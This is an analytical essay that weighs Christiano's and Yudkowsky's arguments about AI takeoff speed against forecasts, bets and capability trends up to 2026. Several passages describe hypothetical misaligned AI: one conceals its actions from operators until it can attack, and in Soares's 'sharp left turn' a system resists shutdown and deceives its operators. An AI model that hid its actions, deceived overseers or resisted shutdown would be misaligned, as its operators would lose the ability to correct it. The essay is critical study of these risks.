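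Christiano and Yudkowsky differed on roughly those two points. Christiano expected AI to speed up AI research gradually. Yudkowsky imagined a "weird powerful prototype" that nobody had put to work on a large share of research, because earlier versions weren't good enough or because big companies hadn't adopted them. He thought AI might go from mediocre to great at self-improvement in a month, or possibly an hour. He based the month on another comparison with evolution. People took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being able to build AI of a sort, which is a very short time by evolutionary standards.

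### Why Christiano expected the slower system to arrive first

Christiano accepted that AI would eventually take over the work of improving AI. He claimed this would happen when AI became about as fast at that work as people were. If people were doubling AI's abilities once a year, an AI that could double them in eleven months would already be taking over. He asked why this would not happen until AI could double them in ten seconds.

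He put the same idea in terms of how long a given AI would need to "foom" without human help, a time he guessed might halve every year. Going from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so an AI that needed two years would exist about 13 years before one that needed two hours, and would have finished long before the faster one arrived. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower system would come first, but not that it would come more than two years ahead. He expected AI to go from being unable to foom at all to being able to do it quickly.

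Christiano thought a sudden takeoff was possible, and very likely if people refused, or were somehow unable, to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day started doing so. He also said he would move toward Yudkowsky's view if AI spending jumped from $100 billion over the field's entire history to $1 trillion in a single year.

### How quick is a slow takeoff?

A simple equation separates smooth growth from slow growth. Let *I* be the speed of AI research, and suppose that

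d*I*/d*t* = *cIᵃ*

where *c* is a constant and *a* measures how strongly faster research feeds back into further speed. Each doubling then takes 2¹⁻ᵃ times as long as the one before it. In the table, the first doubling always takes six months.

| *a* | Successive doublings, in months | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6, 8.5, 12, 17, … | Growth continues, but each doubling takes longer |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, … | Exponential growth |
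| 1.5 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, … | *I* becomes infinite after about 20 months |
| 2 | 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75, … | *I* becomes infinite after 12 months |

When *a* is below 1, AI still improves itself, but each doubling takes longer than the last. At exactly 1, research accelerates at a constant percentage rate. Above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. In practice, limits on chips and electricity, and the time that experiments take, would stop the process at some point, but the equation can't be used to predict when.

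Christiano described the last row. Once AI had made the whole field twice as fast, he said, it might take another six months to double the speed again, then three months, and so on. These times add up to 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months. The tenth doubling, which completes a thousandfold increase, ends less than nine hours before the year is up. Anyone who hadn't read "Takeoff Speeds" would call this a fast takeoff. A reader of the essay complained in 2018 that the term "slow takeoff" suggested human-level robots walking around for decades while society got used to them.

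Christiano got his sense of what is normal from economic history. In *Hyperbolic growth*, he lists how long world output took to double, starting from the year 0. The first doubling took about 1,000 years and the next about 600. Later ones took 200, 100, 40, 40 and 20 years, and the one that ended in 1975 took 15. On average, each took about 55 percent as long as the one before, which would put *a* at roughly 1.9 if the equation described the economy. Long-run growth has therefore been explosive in this sense without a break from one year to the next. But the first doubling after 1975 took 20 years and the one after that longer still, so acceleration can also stop.

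Christiano's test assumes that the next acceleration will be no more abrupt than earlier ones. For AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, Kokotajlo searched the historical record for times when output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. The best candidate is the start of agriculture, around 9000 BC. Output had probably not doubled over the preceding 24,000 years, although the records are sparse. The three centuries after 1300 come close, but output had fallen for two centuries beforehand, and it had doubled during an earlier 1,200-year period. So a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense may have one precedent, the start of agriculture, which transformed how nearly everyone lived.

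### Thresholds in what an AI can hide

Yudkowsky's next argument doesn't require AI's abilities to grow quickly. He imagined an AI that could conceal 95 percent of what it was doing from its operators. It would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect them to catch it. An AI that was very sure it could conceal everything could attack. Going from 95 to 100 percent might take only a small gain in ability, but it would reverse what the AI had reason to do, so nobody would see a slightly less severe attack first.

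He thought developers would face similar incentives. If a company had an AI that could design tiny self-replicating factories, but not ones good enough to protect the world from its rivals, demonstrating it would gain the company nothing and attract unwelcome attention, so the company would keep quiet and wait. Even if the AI improved steadily inside the laboratory, outsiders would see no progress until an enormous advance appeared suddenly.

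Christiano generally answered such arguments by saying that earlier systems could do nearly the same thing as the one that ends the world. If an AI could foom in a day, an AI from years earlier could have done it in a month and would have tried first. This reply works well against the idea of a sudden leap in ability but less well against concealment, because people are more likely to notice a plan that takes a month, which gives the weaker AI a reason to wait.

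A gradual takeoff would give developers more time to study such an AI while it waits, but that helps only if they can detect its hidden motives. Christiano himself told Yudkowsky that what made alignment hard was "nearly totally orthogonal to takeoff speed", although he thought preparing in advance was more valuable if takeoff was fast.

### Regulation and slow adoption

Yudkowsky also expected government restrictions to keep the economy on its usual track. He said researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the time went on getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would save almost no time. In his view, flawless machine translation wouldn't remove the barriers to migration and trade, because most of them aren't linguistic. If governments wanted to double world output, they could open their borders and let people build houses.

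He thought a self-driving car that copes with 99 percent of situations is worth very little, because nobody can build a new city with roads reserved for such cars. World output is also the sum of so many activities, each held back by the others, that improving one barely changes the total. He thought only an AI able to ignore the rules altogether would have a clear effect on the output figures.

Christiano answered that he expected growth to begin in factories, robots, solar panels, mining equipment, semiconductors and data centers, rather than in housing or medicine. Some countries might forbid the expansion, but he thought it unlikely that all would. Cotra added that much of this activity is out of customers' sight and lightly regulated. Google was already using machine learning to manage the load on its own AI chips.

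Yudkowsky partly conceded this point. He said a rise of only about 10 percent in world output would seem to him like part of a foom if it happened because the production of computing power, perhaps 2.5 percent of the economy, had quadrupled. (Quadrupling that share would actually add 7.5 percent.) Christiano thought that by the time AI took over the work of improving itself, AI hardware, software and the research behind them would probably make up a larger share of the economy, 10 to 20 percent.

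Even without regulation, economic output is a poor indicator of how smoothly AI is improving. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else, and points out that AI can advance gradually without a major effect on total output until it is nearly transformative. Suppose AI accounts for 1 percent of output and that part doubles every six months, while the rest grows by 3 percent a year.

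| Year | AI-driven output | Everything else | Total | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 100 | |
| 1 | 4 | 102 | 106 | 6% |
| 2 | 16 | 105 | 121 | 14% |
| 3 | 64 | 108 | 172 | 42% |
| 4 | 256 | 111 | 367 | 113% |

The first one-year doubling begins shortly before the end of year 3. If both growth rates also held before year 0, output at that point is only about two-thirds higher than four years earlier. This takeoff therefore counts as fast under Christiano's test, even though AI-driven output grew at a constant rate throughout. If AI-driven output doubled once a year instead, the takeoff would count as slow.

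Yudkowsky's argument about regulation could therefore be correct without supporting his belief in sudden leaps. It also made his view hard to test. Christiano thought that if the world could end out of nowhere, products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes appear out of nowhere too. Yudkowsky could answer that regulators would hold back the products but not the AI that ended the world. This removed most of the predictions they could have bet on, which frustrated Christiano.

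### AlphaGo, GPT-3 and the Wright brothers

Yudkowsky said that people who believed in smooth progress kept being surprised. He cited AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins far better than researchers in the field had expected. Outside AI, he cited the first airplane, the first nuclear weapons and Bitcoin, which had no predecessor with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He distrusted later accounts that made such advances look gradual, because people can nearly always find some measure that rose smoothly. He recalled that AI researchers had not announced in 2015 that they were about to beat the world's best Go players.

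Christiano argued that AlphaGo's victory over the best human Go players was not much of a break with the past. A graph drawn in 2014, before AlphaGo, showed programs improving by about one "stone" (a unit of playing strength) a year from 1980 to 2015. Programs played like strong amateurs by 2012, and four years later AlphaGo was four or five stones better, one of which came from using more computation during play. Yudkowsky suspected that stones compressed the differences between professionals, and said the obvious measure was Elo, a rating scale based on how often one player beats another.

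DeepMind's next system was harder to explain. Christiano estimated that it was about 3,200 Elo points above the best program of 2012. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, so DeepMind had made 16 years of ordinary progress in about five. He first estimated that the system was five years ahead of schedule, but after allowing for extra hardware and flaws in the ratings, he revised this to about ten, which he admitted was "just a lot bigger than 5".

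His explanation was that hardly anyone had been trying. Individual programmers had written many of the best Go programs before a large company assigned a team to the problem. He thought big leaps happen where few people are working and become rare once an industry has spent billions, because its engineers have already found the easy improvements. He saw no such leaps in translation, image recognition or self-driving cars. GPT-3 was much better than GPT-2, but OpenAI had spent about a hundred times as much on it. Airplanes had to become far better than the Wright brothers' before they mattered, and by then there was an aircraft industry.

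Christiano accepted that nuclear weapons were close to Yudkowsky's picture, and called them the outer limit of what seemed plausible. But the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars. It was also run by a country that accounted for about 35 percent of the world's munitions spending, so the breakthrough came from the place where people were already trying hardest.

Yudkowsky thought what mattered was how much others were spending on the same idea, not the total spent on the field. Many people were investing in better software when DeepMind's small team built AlphaGo, and many were building vehicles when the Wright brothers flew, but nobody else was spending comparable sums on quite the same idea in either case. He thought AI companies could likewise spend a trillion dollars on promising systems while the dangerous one came from "a weird prototype off to one side". In his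 view, Christiano could be right only if investors knew which path led to AGI and several of them were already pursuing it.

Christiano makes the stronger case in this exchange about how AI has usually progressed, but his account of Go describes an exception, in which a well-funded laboratory took up a neglected problem and got ten years ahead of everyone else. He expected no such exception for AGI because he didn't think the important problem would be neglected. That is a forecast about investors and companies, and neither man could derive it from anything about intelligence.

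### Calendar speed, broken trends and thresholds

Much of the confusion in the debate comes from using "fast" for three different things, which can occur separately. A takeoff can be fast in that little time passes between human-level AI and something far beyond it. It can also be a jump, with AI suddenly well above where earlier progress pointed. And there can be a threshold in danger, where a small gain in ability turns a harmless system into a lethal one.

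| Case | Quick by the calendar? | Off the earlier trend? | Threshold in danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's doublings after 6, 3 and 1.5 months | Yes | No | Possibly |
| DeepMind's Go programs | Yes | Yes, by about ten years | No |
| An AI that gradually becomes able to hide everything it does | Not necessarily | No | Yes |

Christiano mainly claimed that progress would not jump far off the trend. He was much closer to MIRI than to most economists on how quickly takeoff would happen. A commenter on "Takeoff Speeds" summarized MIRI's position as the view that AGI would destroy or save the world within five years of being developed, and Christiano's timetable is well within that limit. The commenter thought the two sides disagreed less about whether takeoff would take months or years than about whether AGI would be preceded by an AI nearly as good in every way that mattered.

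Yudkowsky's arguments don't all support the same kind of abruptness. His examples from evolution and Go are about jumps. His nuclear pile example is about a threshold, and supports a claim about speed only with further assumptions. Concealment doesn't require a jump or rapid progress. Regulation explains why the public might see nothing coming even if AI improved steadily. Much of what he believed therefore doesn't depend on the case for jumps.

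He said this a day after his first reply to the essay. He was willing to imagine that AGI would come from a crowded industry making many small, predictable improvements, with no secrets and no company far ahead. He thought it unlikely, but not impossible, that a major technology would develop this way. Even in that case, he expected "weird, discontinuous, and fatal behaviors" and thought everyone would still die.

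## Whose predictions about the speed of progress have held up?

Christiano wanted to settle the takeoff argument with forecasts. In September 2021 he complained that Yudkowsky kept saying AlphaGo and GPT-3 had caught other people out, without having made his own predictions beforehand. Christiano offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology, and the two spent part of that autumn looking for something to bet on.

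They found very little. Yudkowsky called his own story "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply", and said that both of them would extrapolate straight lines in the near term. Christiano wasn't certain of a slow takeoff. When a commenter on a second conversation between the two, from that November, questioned his confidence, Christiano put about 30 percent on a fast takeoff by his own definition and 10 to 20 percent on the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky imagined.

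### Coding assistants

Christiano thought that Codex, a code-writing model OpenAI had recently released, was still useless in practice. He expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would make programming much faster well before any takeoff. He roughly guessed that Codex's income would quickly reach something under $10 million a year and then double every year.

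Yudkowsky expected jumps in what Codex could do, but said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it advanced rapidly within two and programmers adopted it everywhere. He was willing to consider betting on "literally anything else" against a precise version of Christiano's forecast. Christiano wanted to bet on whether the value would be above or below some figure, because only big jumps would surprise him.

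Christiano was right that AI would take over a lot of programming before any takeoff. The AI company Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. But Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised software releases by only 30 percent, while raising coding activity by up to 180 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026).

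Christiano's guess about Codex's income was far too low. His curve doubles every year from $10 million in 2021, which gives $320 million in 2026. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion* (Reuters, August 2026) reports, citing a source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. If even 1 percent of that came from programming, Anthropic alone was earning twice what Christiano's curve implied for Codex.

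The growth was uneven, too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of about 80 times in the first quarter, roughly tripling in three months, when the company had planned for an annualized rate of 10 times (Clubic, *"It surprised us"*, May 2026). Yudkowsky had said that if he were betting on a big jump in income, he would pick a lightly regulated product such as Codex. He never made that bet, though it would have been a good one. But revenue is poor evidence about Christiano's main claim, which was that usefulness would rise smoothly apart from steps caused by companies' decisions about when to release something.

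### What "pretty darn prohibited" covered

Christiano had said that things would get crazy before anyone built the most dangerous AI. When Yudkowsky asked what he meant, Christiano described Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, an enormous expansion of chip manufacturing, and valuations high enough to put a significant fraction of world output into AI research. He guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and said he was betting on something more like trillions.

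Yudkowsky asked whether investors would be hoping for future profits or whether profits would already be in the trillions. Christiano said investors would mostly be hoping, but that revenues would probably also be in the trillions. Yudkowsky replied that "this all sure does sound 'pretty darn prohibited' on my model".

So the remark was about trillions in investment combined with roughly trillions in revenue before the end of the world, and it didn't rule out very large spending. A few minutes later he asked why Christiano's argument needed trillions, when many companies investing "mere hundreds of billions" would seem to be enough. He could also imagine AI earning trillions from something regulators couldn't stop, such as chatbots that talk hundreds of millions of people into giving away much of their income, though he didn't expect it.

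Investment has since moved a long way toward Christiano's picture. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) put the four companies' planned capital spending 77 percent above the $410 billion they spent in 2025. Not all of that is for AI, and spending on buildings and chips isn't spending on research. Revenue is much further from the trillions. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026), which cites unnamed sources, gave a figure for OpenAI that would bring its combined revenue with Anthropic to about $135 billion a year.

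The scenario Yudkowsky called prohibited therefore hasn't happened. But he doubted it because he thought regulation would keep AI from making the profits that attract such investment, and investors have been less discouraged than this reasoning implies.

Christiano's most specific market forecast has done badly. He thought that Nvidia was selling its AI chips at about a tenfold markup and that competitors would erode it, so he predicted that its stock would fall relative to those of other companies exposed to AI. He had lost a similar bet with his own money the year before. Nvidia's quarterly revenue has since reached $96 billion, $89 billion of it from data centers, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion* (August 2026). Sales figures don't settle a claim about relative stock prices, but these don't suggest that Nvidia is losing its lead. Yudkowsky made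 no counterprediction, so Christiano's miss doesn't count in his favor.

### A false alarm over Atari

In November 2021 Yudkowsky thought he had found a result that was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view". A new program, EfficientZero, had learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames, whereas DeepMind's earlier MuZero had trained on 200 million. Taken at face value, this was a 2,000-fold improvement.

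However, MuZero had apparently reached higher scores with its longer training. Gwern, a writer who follows AI research closely, estimated that the older method would have needed only about four times as much play to match the new one. Christiano guessed that the two previous steps had brought gains of about fourfold and then twofold, so another fourfold gain was not unusual. DeepMind also published similar work almost immediately afterward, which weakened the impression that outsiders had suddenly overtaken it. Yudkowsky agreed that fourfold progress over two years was normal for software, and conceded that Christiano had won "a Bayes point".

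Christiano also argued in his defense, as he had with Go, that few people had been working on the problem. A commenter objected that this depends on how one defines a field. If a small group suddenly built transformative AI with some new technique, a defender of Christiano could always say afterward that nobody else had been working on *that technique*. Christiano replied that an uncrowded technology does sometimes overtake the best existing way of doing something people care about, but that such cases are a small part of progress. He said that big AI applications that come from clever insights in uncrowded fields would seriously challenge his view.

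Yudkowsky made a fair point about keeping score. Even if progress is jerky, it will look smooth nearly all the time, so Christiano would win small amounts of credit in most weeks and Yudkowsky would win a larger amount back every year or two. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that Christiano thinks any given month has a 1 percent chance of bringing a big jump and Yudkowsky thinks it has a 5 percent chance. The evidence from one month is then

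- log₂(0.99/0.95) ≈ 0.06 bits for Christiano if there is no jump
- log₂(0.05/0.01) ≈ 2.3 bits for Yudkowsky if there is one.

Christiano needs 39 ordinary months to make up for one jump. Over five years, he would finish 1.2 bits ahead with one jump, and Yudkowsky would finish ahead by the same amount with two. The result depends on whether a single event counts as a jump, and the two men never agreed on a definition.

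### The olympiad bet

The clearest disagreement Yudkowsky and Christiano found was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of six problems for school students. Yudkowsky suspected that automated theorem proving needed one key trick, and that an AI might win gold only a year after a burst of shocking headlines. Christiano, who had been at the olympiad in 2008, first put the chance of an AI gold by the end of 2025 at under 4 percent. After looking through past contests and seeing how often four of the six problems had been enough for gold, he raised his figure to 8 percent. Yudkowsky put it at 16 percent or more.

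Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) describes a bet with Yudkowsky on whether an AI built before the contest would win gold, under the usual time limits, at one of the four International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. They staked their credibility. Christiano also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those years at 4 percent, but Yudkowsky never gave a number for that.

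In July 2024 DeepMind's systems reached the silver-medal standard. As a commenter noted under *AI achieves silver medal standard*, they solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days over others. They therefore far exceeded the contest's time limits. OpenAI and Google both announced gold-level results a year later.

Whether this met the terms was not entirely clear, because Yudkowsky and Christiano had at different times spoken of "the end of 2025" and of systems built before the olympiad. A question on the prediction market Manifold, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?*, would resolve in Yudkowsky's favor if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. According to a reader of Christiano's post, it resolved that way, with Christiano's confirmation.

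Yudkowsky won, but he too had thought a gold medal unlikely. His probability was twice Christiano's, so the result is one bit of evidence in his favor. If every AI had failed, that would have been about an eighth of a bit in Christiano's favor (log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13). Traders on Manifold gave a higher probability than either of them. The market stood at 58 percent soon after it opened, before one trader bet it down to 40.

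Christiano said in advance that losing the bet might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent. But he called the bet mostly a "brute test" of an intuition about a field he had never worked in. Few people had invested in theorem proving and there was almost no trend to extrapolate, so even a leap there would be weak evidence about progress in crowded fields. One commenter thought onlookers should increase Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's by about 5 percent, not double it, because neither man had put much effort into the question, and that seems closer to the right response.

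The bet was also only about when AI would reach gold, so Christiano could lose it whether AI leapt ahead or improved steadily but faster than he expected. Going from silver to gold in a year looks more like steady improvement. The result is therefore better evidence that he underestimated the pace of AI progress than that he was wrong about its smoothness.

### The trend in capability

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts that length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is an average of one doubling about every five months. METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with 196 days since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute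 and Anthropic have since estimated that the doubling time is closer to four months.

These figures fit Christiano's view that progress would be fast and fairly regular, with some acceleration. But METR's method stops working at the capability levels most relevant to the dispute. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) reports only that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, because METR's existing tasks don't support reliable measurements beyond that. If a later model had made a large jump, this test couldn't have measured its size.

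The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the index had grown about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year, and the rate has hardly changed since. So the index shows faster progress from 2024 but no sudden jump in scores. The commenter who objected to Christiano's boundaries had predicted something similar, that a new idea would usually change the rate of progress before it changed the level much.

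Individual benchmarks have moved far more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best AI scored 0.5 percent when it came out in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent in September. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, went from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 98 percent in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (The comparison is inexact, because Epoch corrected the problems in between.)

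Christiano had expected AI to move slowly through the human range on many tasks, and on these two it didn't. They are the best evidence in the record for Yudkowsky's expectations about speed, but there are two reasons to be cautious about them. First, people design such tests to be just beyond current models, and a score between 0 and 100 tends to rise steeply in the middle even if the underlying ability improves steadily. A commenter made this point in 2021 about an earlier collection of tests. Second, scores depend on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent, but on the same day it scored 99.9 percent with a setup that used OpenAI's own features for managing its working memory.

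A smooth average can also hide the capabilities that matter most. In 2021 another commenter played down GPT-3 as only a year or two ahead of the trend on Penn Treebank, a test of how well a model predicts text. Gwern replied that nobody had used that trend to foresee what GPT-3 could do, such as picking up a new task from a few examples. Likewise, someone who knew that Epoch's index would rise by 15 points next year would still not know whether the resulting AI could escape from its developers.

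### Has AI research begun to run itself?

Christiano predicted that AI would automate AI research gradually, before the end of the world. When he talked of AI doing all of that research, Yudkowsky said this "sounds to me like something that happens after the end of the world". Yudkowsky added that he didn't want to sound very definite until he understood what Christiano meant.

Anthropic (September 2026) said in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading it. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security (September 2026) noted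 in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that people had to step in on over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

The nuclear-pile arithmetic gives a rough idea of what Anthropic's figure could mean. If AI made 26 percent of all improvements, *k* would be 0.26, far below the threshold of 1, and progress would be about 1.35 times as fast as people could manage alone. This estimate probably overstates the acceleration, because leading a quarter of the work under supervision isn't the same as producing a quarter of the improvements.

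Other evidence also suggests that the loop is weak so far. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam judged the scores on OpenAI's tests of real research tasks to be flat. Growth in Epoch's index has not accelerated again since 2024, but that rules out only a strong loop, because a 35 percent speedup that had built up over six months would have added a point or two, too little to notice.

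Amodei nevertheless wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". If he means that AI now contributes noticeably to making better AI, his own company's figures support him, but they don't show a process that would continue without people. Still, the share rose quickly, from under 1 to 26 percent in six months, and if it keeps climbing at that rate, Christiano's gradual automation may not last long.

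### What would count against Yudkowsky?

Smooth progress so far doesn't refute someone who expects a sudden end, because on that view trends can look normal until very late. In November 2021 Yudkowsky was drafting a story in which the world starts to end after Google publishes a technique that looks like only a 20 percent improvement. Another project adapts it and gets a kind of learning to work that had never worked before.

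Bensinger raised a related doubt in a later discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. He didn't see how the usually small impact of innovations bore on whether some undiscovered algorithm could do scientific reasoning as well as a person without enormous computing power, since that is a fact about the world.

Yudkowsky did name some observations in advance that would fit Christiano's view better than his own.

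| What he named | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| World output doubles within four years, before the world ends | Nowhere close |
| AI causes 10% growth in world output in a year | Not yet |
| Somebody spends $10 trillion training one model | Nearly 14 times the four big companies' planned capital spending for 2026 |
| Programmers of a certain level (he gave Mike Blume as the example) earn $10 million a year | Not yet; Christiano didn't expect many of these either |

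Yudkowsky said his model didn't forbid the 10 percent growth, but that it would sound much more like Christiano's prophecy coming true. He called their list of signs a "pretty bare portfolio". All four are extreme outcomes that would probably come late in any takeoff, so their absence in 2026 is little evidence for his view. Christiano also expected most of them to come later. He gave at least a 25 percent chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10 percent before 2045, and remarked that Yudkowsky would find it hard to collect on such a bet unless the world ended.

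Research automation will probably provide a better test sooner. In November 2021, when Christiano asked about AI replacing people at designing better robots, Yudkowsky said it sounded as if "the world is about to end or has already ended". He gave no percentage or deadline. But if AI did most of the work of designing new AI for two or three years, and progress sped up without running away, that would be hard to reconcile with what he said.

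## Would a slow takeoff have raised their estimate of survival?

In his September 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky described a scenario that would meet Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff and wrote, "SO WHAT. EVERYONE STILL DIES." In the scenario, which he made up while responding to "Takeoff Speeds", a group uses an advanced successor to GPT-3 on Twitter to persuade voters and politicians in a few developed countries to open their borders and permit more housing. World output doubles over four years, and only afterward does anyone build an AGI, which ends the world.

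He gave the same answer again later that evening, after conceding that somebody might release a superhuman translator six months before the end and make a lot of money from it. He also considered a fairly dumb AI with huge effects on the world and asked how it would "modify that we all die".

These examples are easy to dismiss because the AI in them has so little in common with AGI. People wouldn't learn how to control a system that can do its own science from a chatbot that doubled the economy by changing immigration law. Christiano was instead describing AI that gradually takes over research and industry, while people work closely with each generation before building the next. Yudkowsky's answer doesn't settle whether that would help, but he also had other arguments that apply to Christiano's scenario.

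### What a slow takeoff would leave unsolved

In "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano argued that if it is worth raising some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth raising half as much six months earlier to train one that could transform the world but not take it over. The earlier AI would have brought in six months of enormous profits. The same reasoning applies to military power, so no developer should suddenly get far ahead of everyone else.

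Yudkowsky objected that this takes alignment for granted. A developer profits from a powerful AI only if the AI does what it is told while working at full strength. If nobody knows how to ensure that, the developer has to hold it back. Yudkowsky thought any AI that could transform the world quickly, in spite of regulators, could also improve itself explosively if someone let it run longer, so its operators would be relying on having "politely asked it not to FOOM".

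So he pictured a slow takeoff as a period in which several developers had dangerous systems they couldn't safely use, rather than one in which trustworthy AIs protected the world from slightly stronger ones. Sensible developers would wait until they could do something that permanently stopped anyone from ending the world. If that took much longer than six months, or if others had similar technology, somebody else would build an AI that improved itself all the way. Likewise, if a developer noticed early signs of trouble and backed off, its staff would try to align the system, fail, and watch a rival carry on.

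A slow takeoff might even make the problem of rivals worse. Christiano expected smooth progress partly because he expected a crowded industry, and in a crowded industry a cautious leader has many competitors close behind. Suppose each rival has a 90 percent chance of stopping when the leader stops. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them stop is 59 percent with five rivals and 12 percent with twenty. A treaty or a shared scare could make them stop together, in which case these figures wouldn't apply.

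But the rivals matter only if the careful developer still can't align its AI after years of practice on earlier ones. In his comments on "Takeoff Speeds", Yudkowsky mostly assumes it can't.

### The sharp left turn, step by step

In *A central AI alignment problem* (June 2022), Soares gives a fuller account of how alignment would fail. He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AI systems in video games and other simulations. The systems pursue goals that the staff describe in English. They let certain characters remove them from a game, which is supposed to teach them to accept being switched off, and they learn not to strip-mine in Minecraft. They answer moral questions as well as any others, and OpenMind concludes that alignment was easy.

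Then one system's abilities begin to apply far outside its training. Soares thinks this will happen sooner or later because many different tasks reward the same habits of accurate and useful thinking. He compares these habits to arithmetic, whose few laws apply to apples and to anything else people count. He calls them an "attractor well" because systems will tend to develop the same way of thinking if developers push them hard enough. An AI doesn't have to get far in developing it to become dangerous. He supposes that it masters physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less by itself.

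The well determines how the AI thinks but not its objective, which Soares calls a "free parameter" because the rest of the system leaves it open. Yudkowsky argues similarly in point 21 that training corrects an AI's false beliefs but doesn't reliably correct its goal.

Finally, the AI's better thinking undermines its earlier good behavior. OpenMind's system left games when told to because training had given it that habit. Once it can reason about the real world, it has a reason to resist shutdown, which Yudkowsky gave in point 23, and a reason to deceive its operators if that helps. But it still avoids convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely, as it was trained to, because accurate beliefs are still useful.

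Soares's main evidence is human evolution, as it was for Yudkowsky. He adds that our ape ancestors couldn't have reasoned about reproductive success even if they had wanted to. When humans became able to understand it, they didn't adopt it as their aim.

### How sharp does the turn have to be?

The AI Alignment Forum's short reference entry *Sharp Left Turn* defines the idea without mentioning speed. In that definition, an AI's capabilities come to apply across many domains as it trains, but its earlier alignment properties do not. Soares also said he wasn't talking about recursive self-improvement. He considered it one possible route to the turn, but pointed out that humans far surpassed other animals without being able to redesign their own minds.

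The mechanism therefore doesn't need a fast takeoff or a jump off the earlier trend. The AI's objective is just as unconstrained if the slide takes ten years. Soares does rely on abruptness when he concludes that OpenMind will be caught unprepared, because he expects alignment to fail "in the same stroke" as capabilities leap forward.

If the system instead changed slowly, its habit of accepting shutdown would probably weaken in a few situations first, before it could resist effectively. OpenMind could notice, work out what had gone wrong and try another method. Soares can rule this out only if the AI's abilities broaden faster than people can find and repair the damage, or if the AI hides the damage until it can win. The first condition is a much weaker requirement than a takeoff of hours, since serious research on a new failure could take years, but a slow enough takeoff would still not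 meet it.

Soares often heard the related objection that some larger organization, such as a government, would have a slightly worse AGI before a small team could build one able to kill everyone, and would prevent any single AI from taking control of the future. He answered that natural selection worked continuously and still produced a sharp kink when humans arrived. With machines, humans far exceed other animals' records for airspeed, altitude and carrying capacity.

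Soares's critics replied that natural selection wasn't optimizing intelligently, that humans may not have been so far above the trend, or that the decisive invention was culture, which AI can't invent a second time. He listed these replies but declined to argue further, writing only that failing to believe the hard problem exists is a sure way to avoid tackling it. This is the weakest passage in the post, because his conclusion depends on the kind of abruptness his critics were disputing. He acknowledged, though, that people have a better chance than natural selection did, because they can foresee the difficulty and adjust their training methods.

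Elsewhere in the post, he wrote that people would probably have to master general intelligence before they had worked with it for long, because they seemed likely to kill themselves by accident "within a few years" of having AGIs unless someone carried out a pivotal act. This made alignment trickier, but he wrote that it was "not enough to undermine my hope", unlike the field's neglect of the hard parts. This suggests that more years of working with AGI would have made the problem easier in his view, but wouldn't by themselves have removed his main reason for pessimism.

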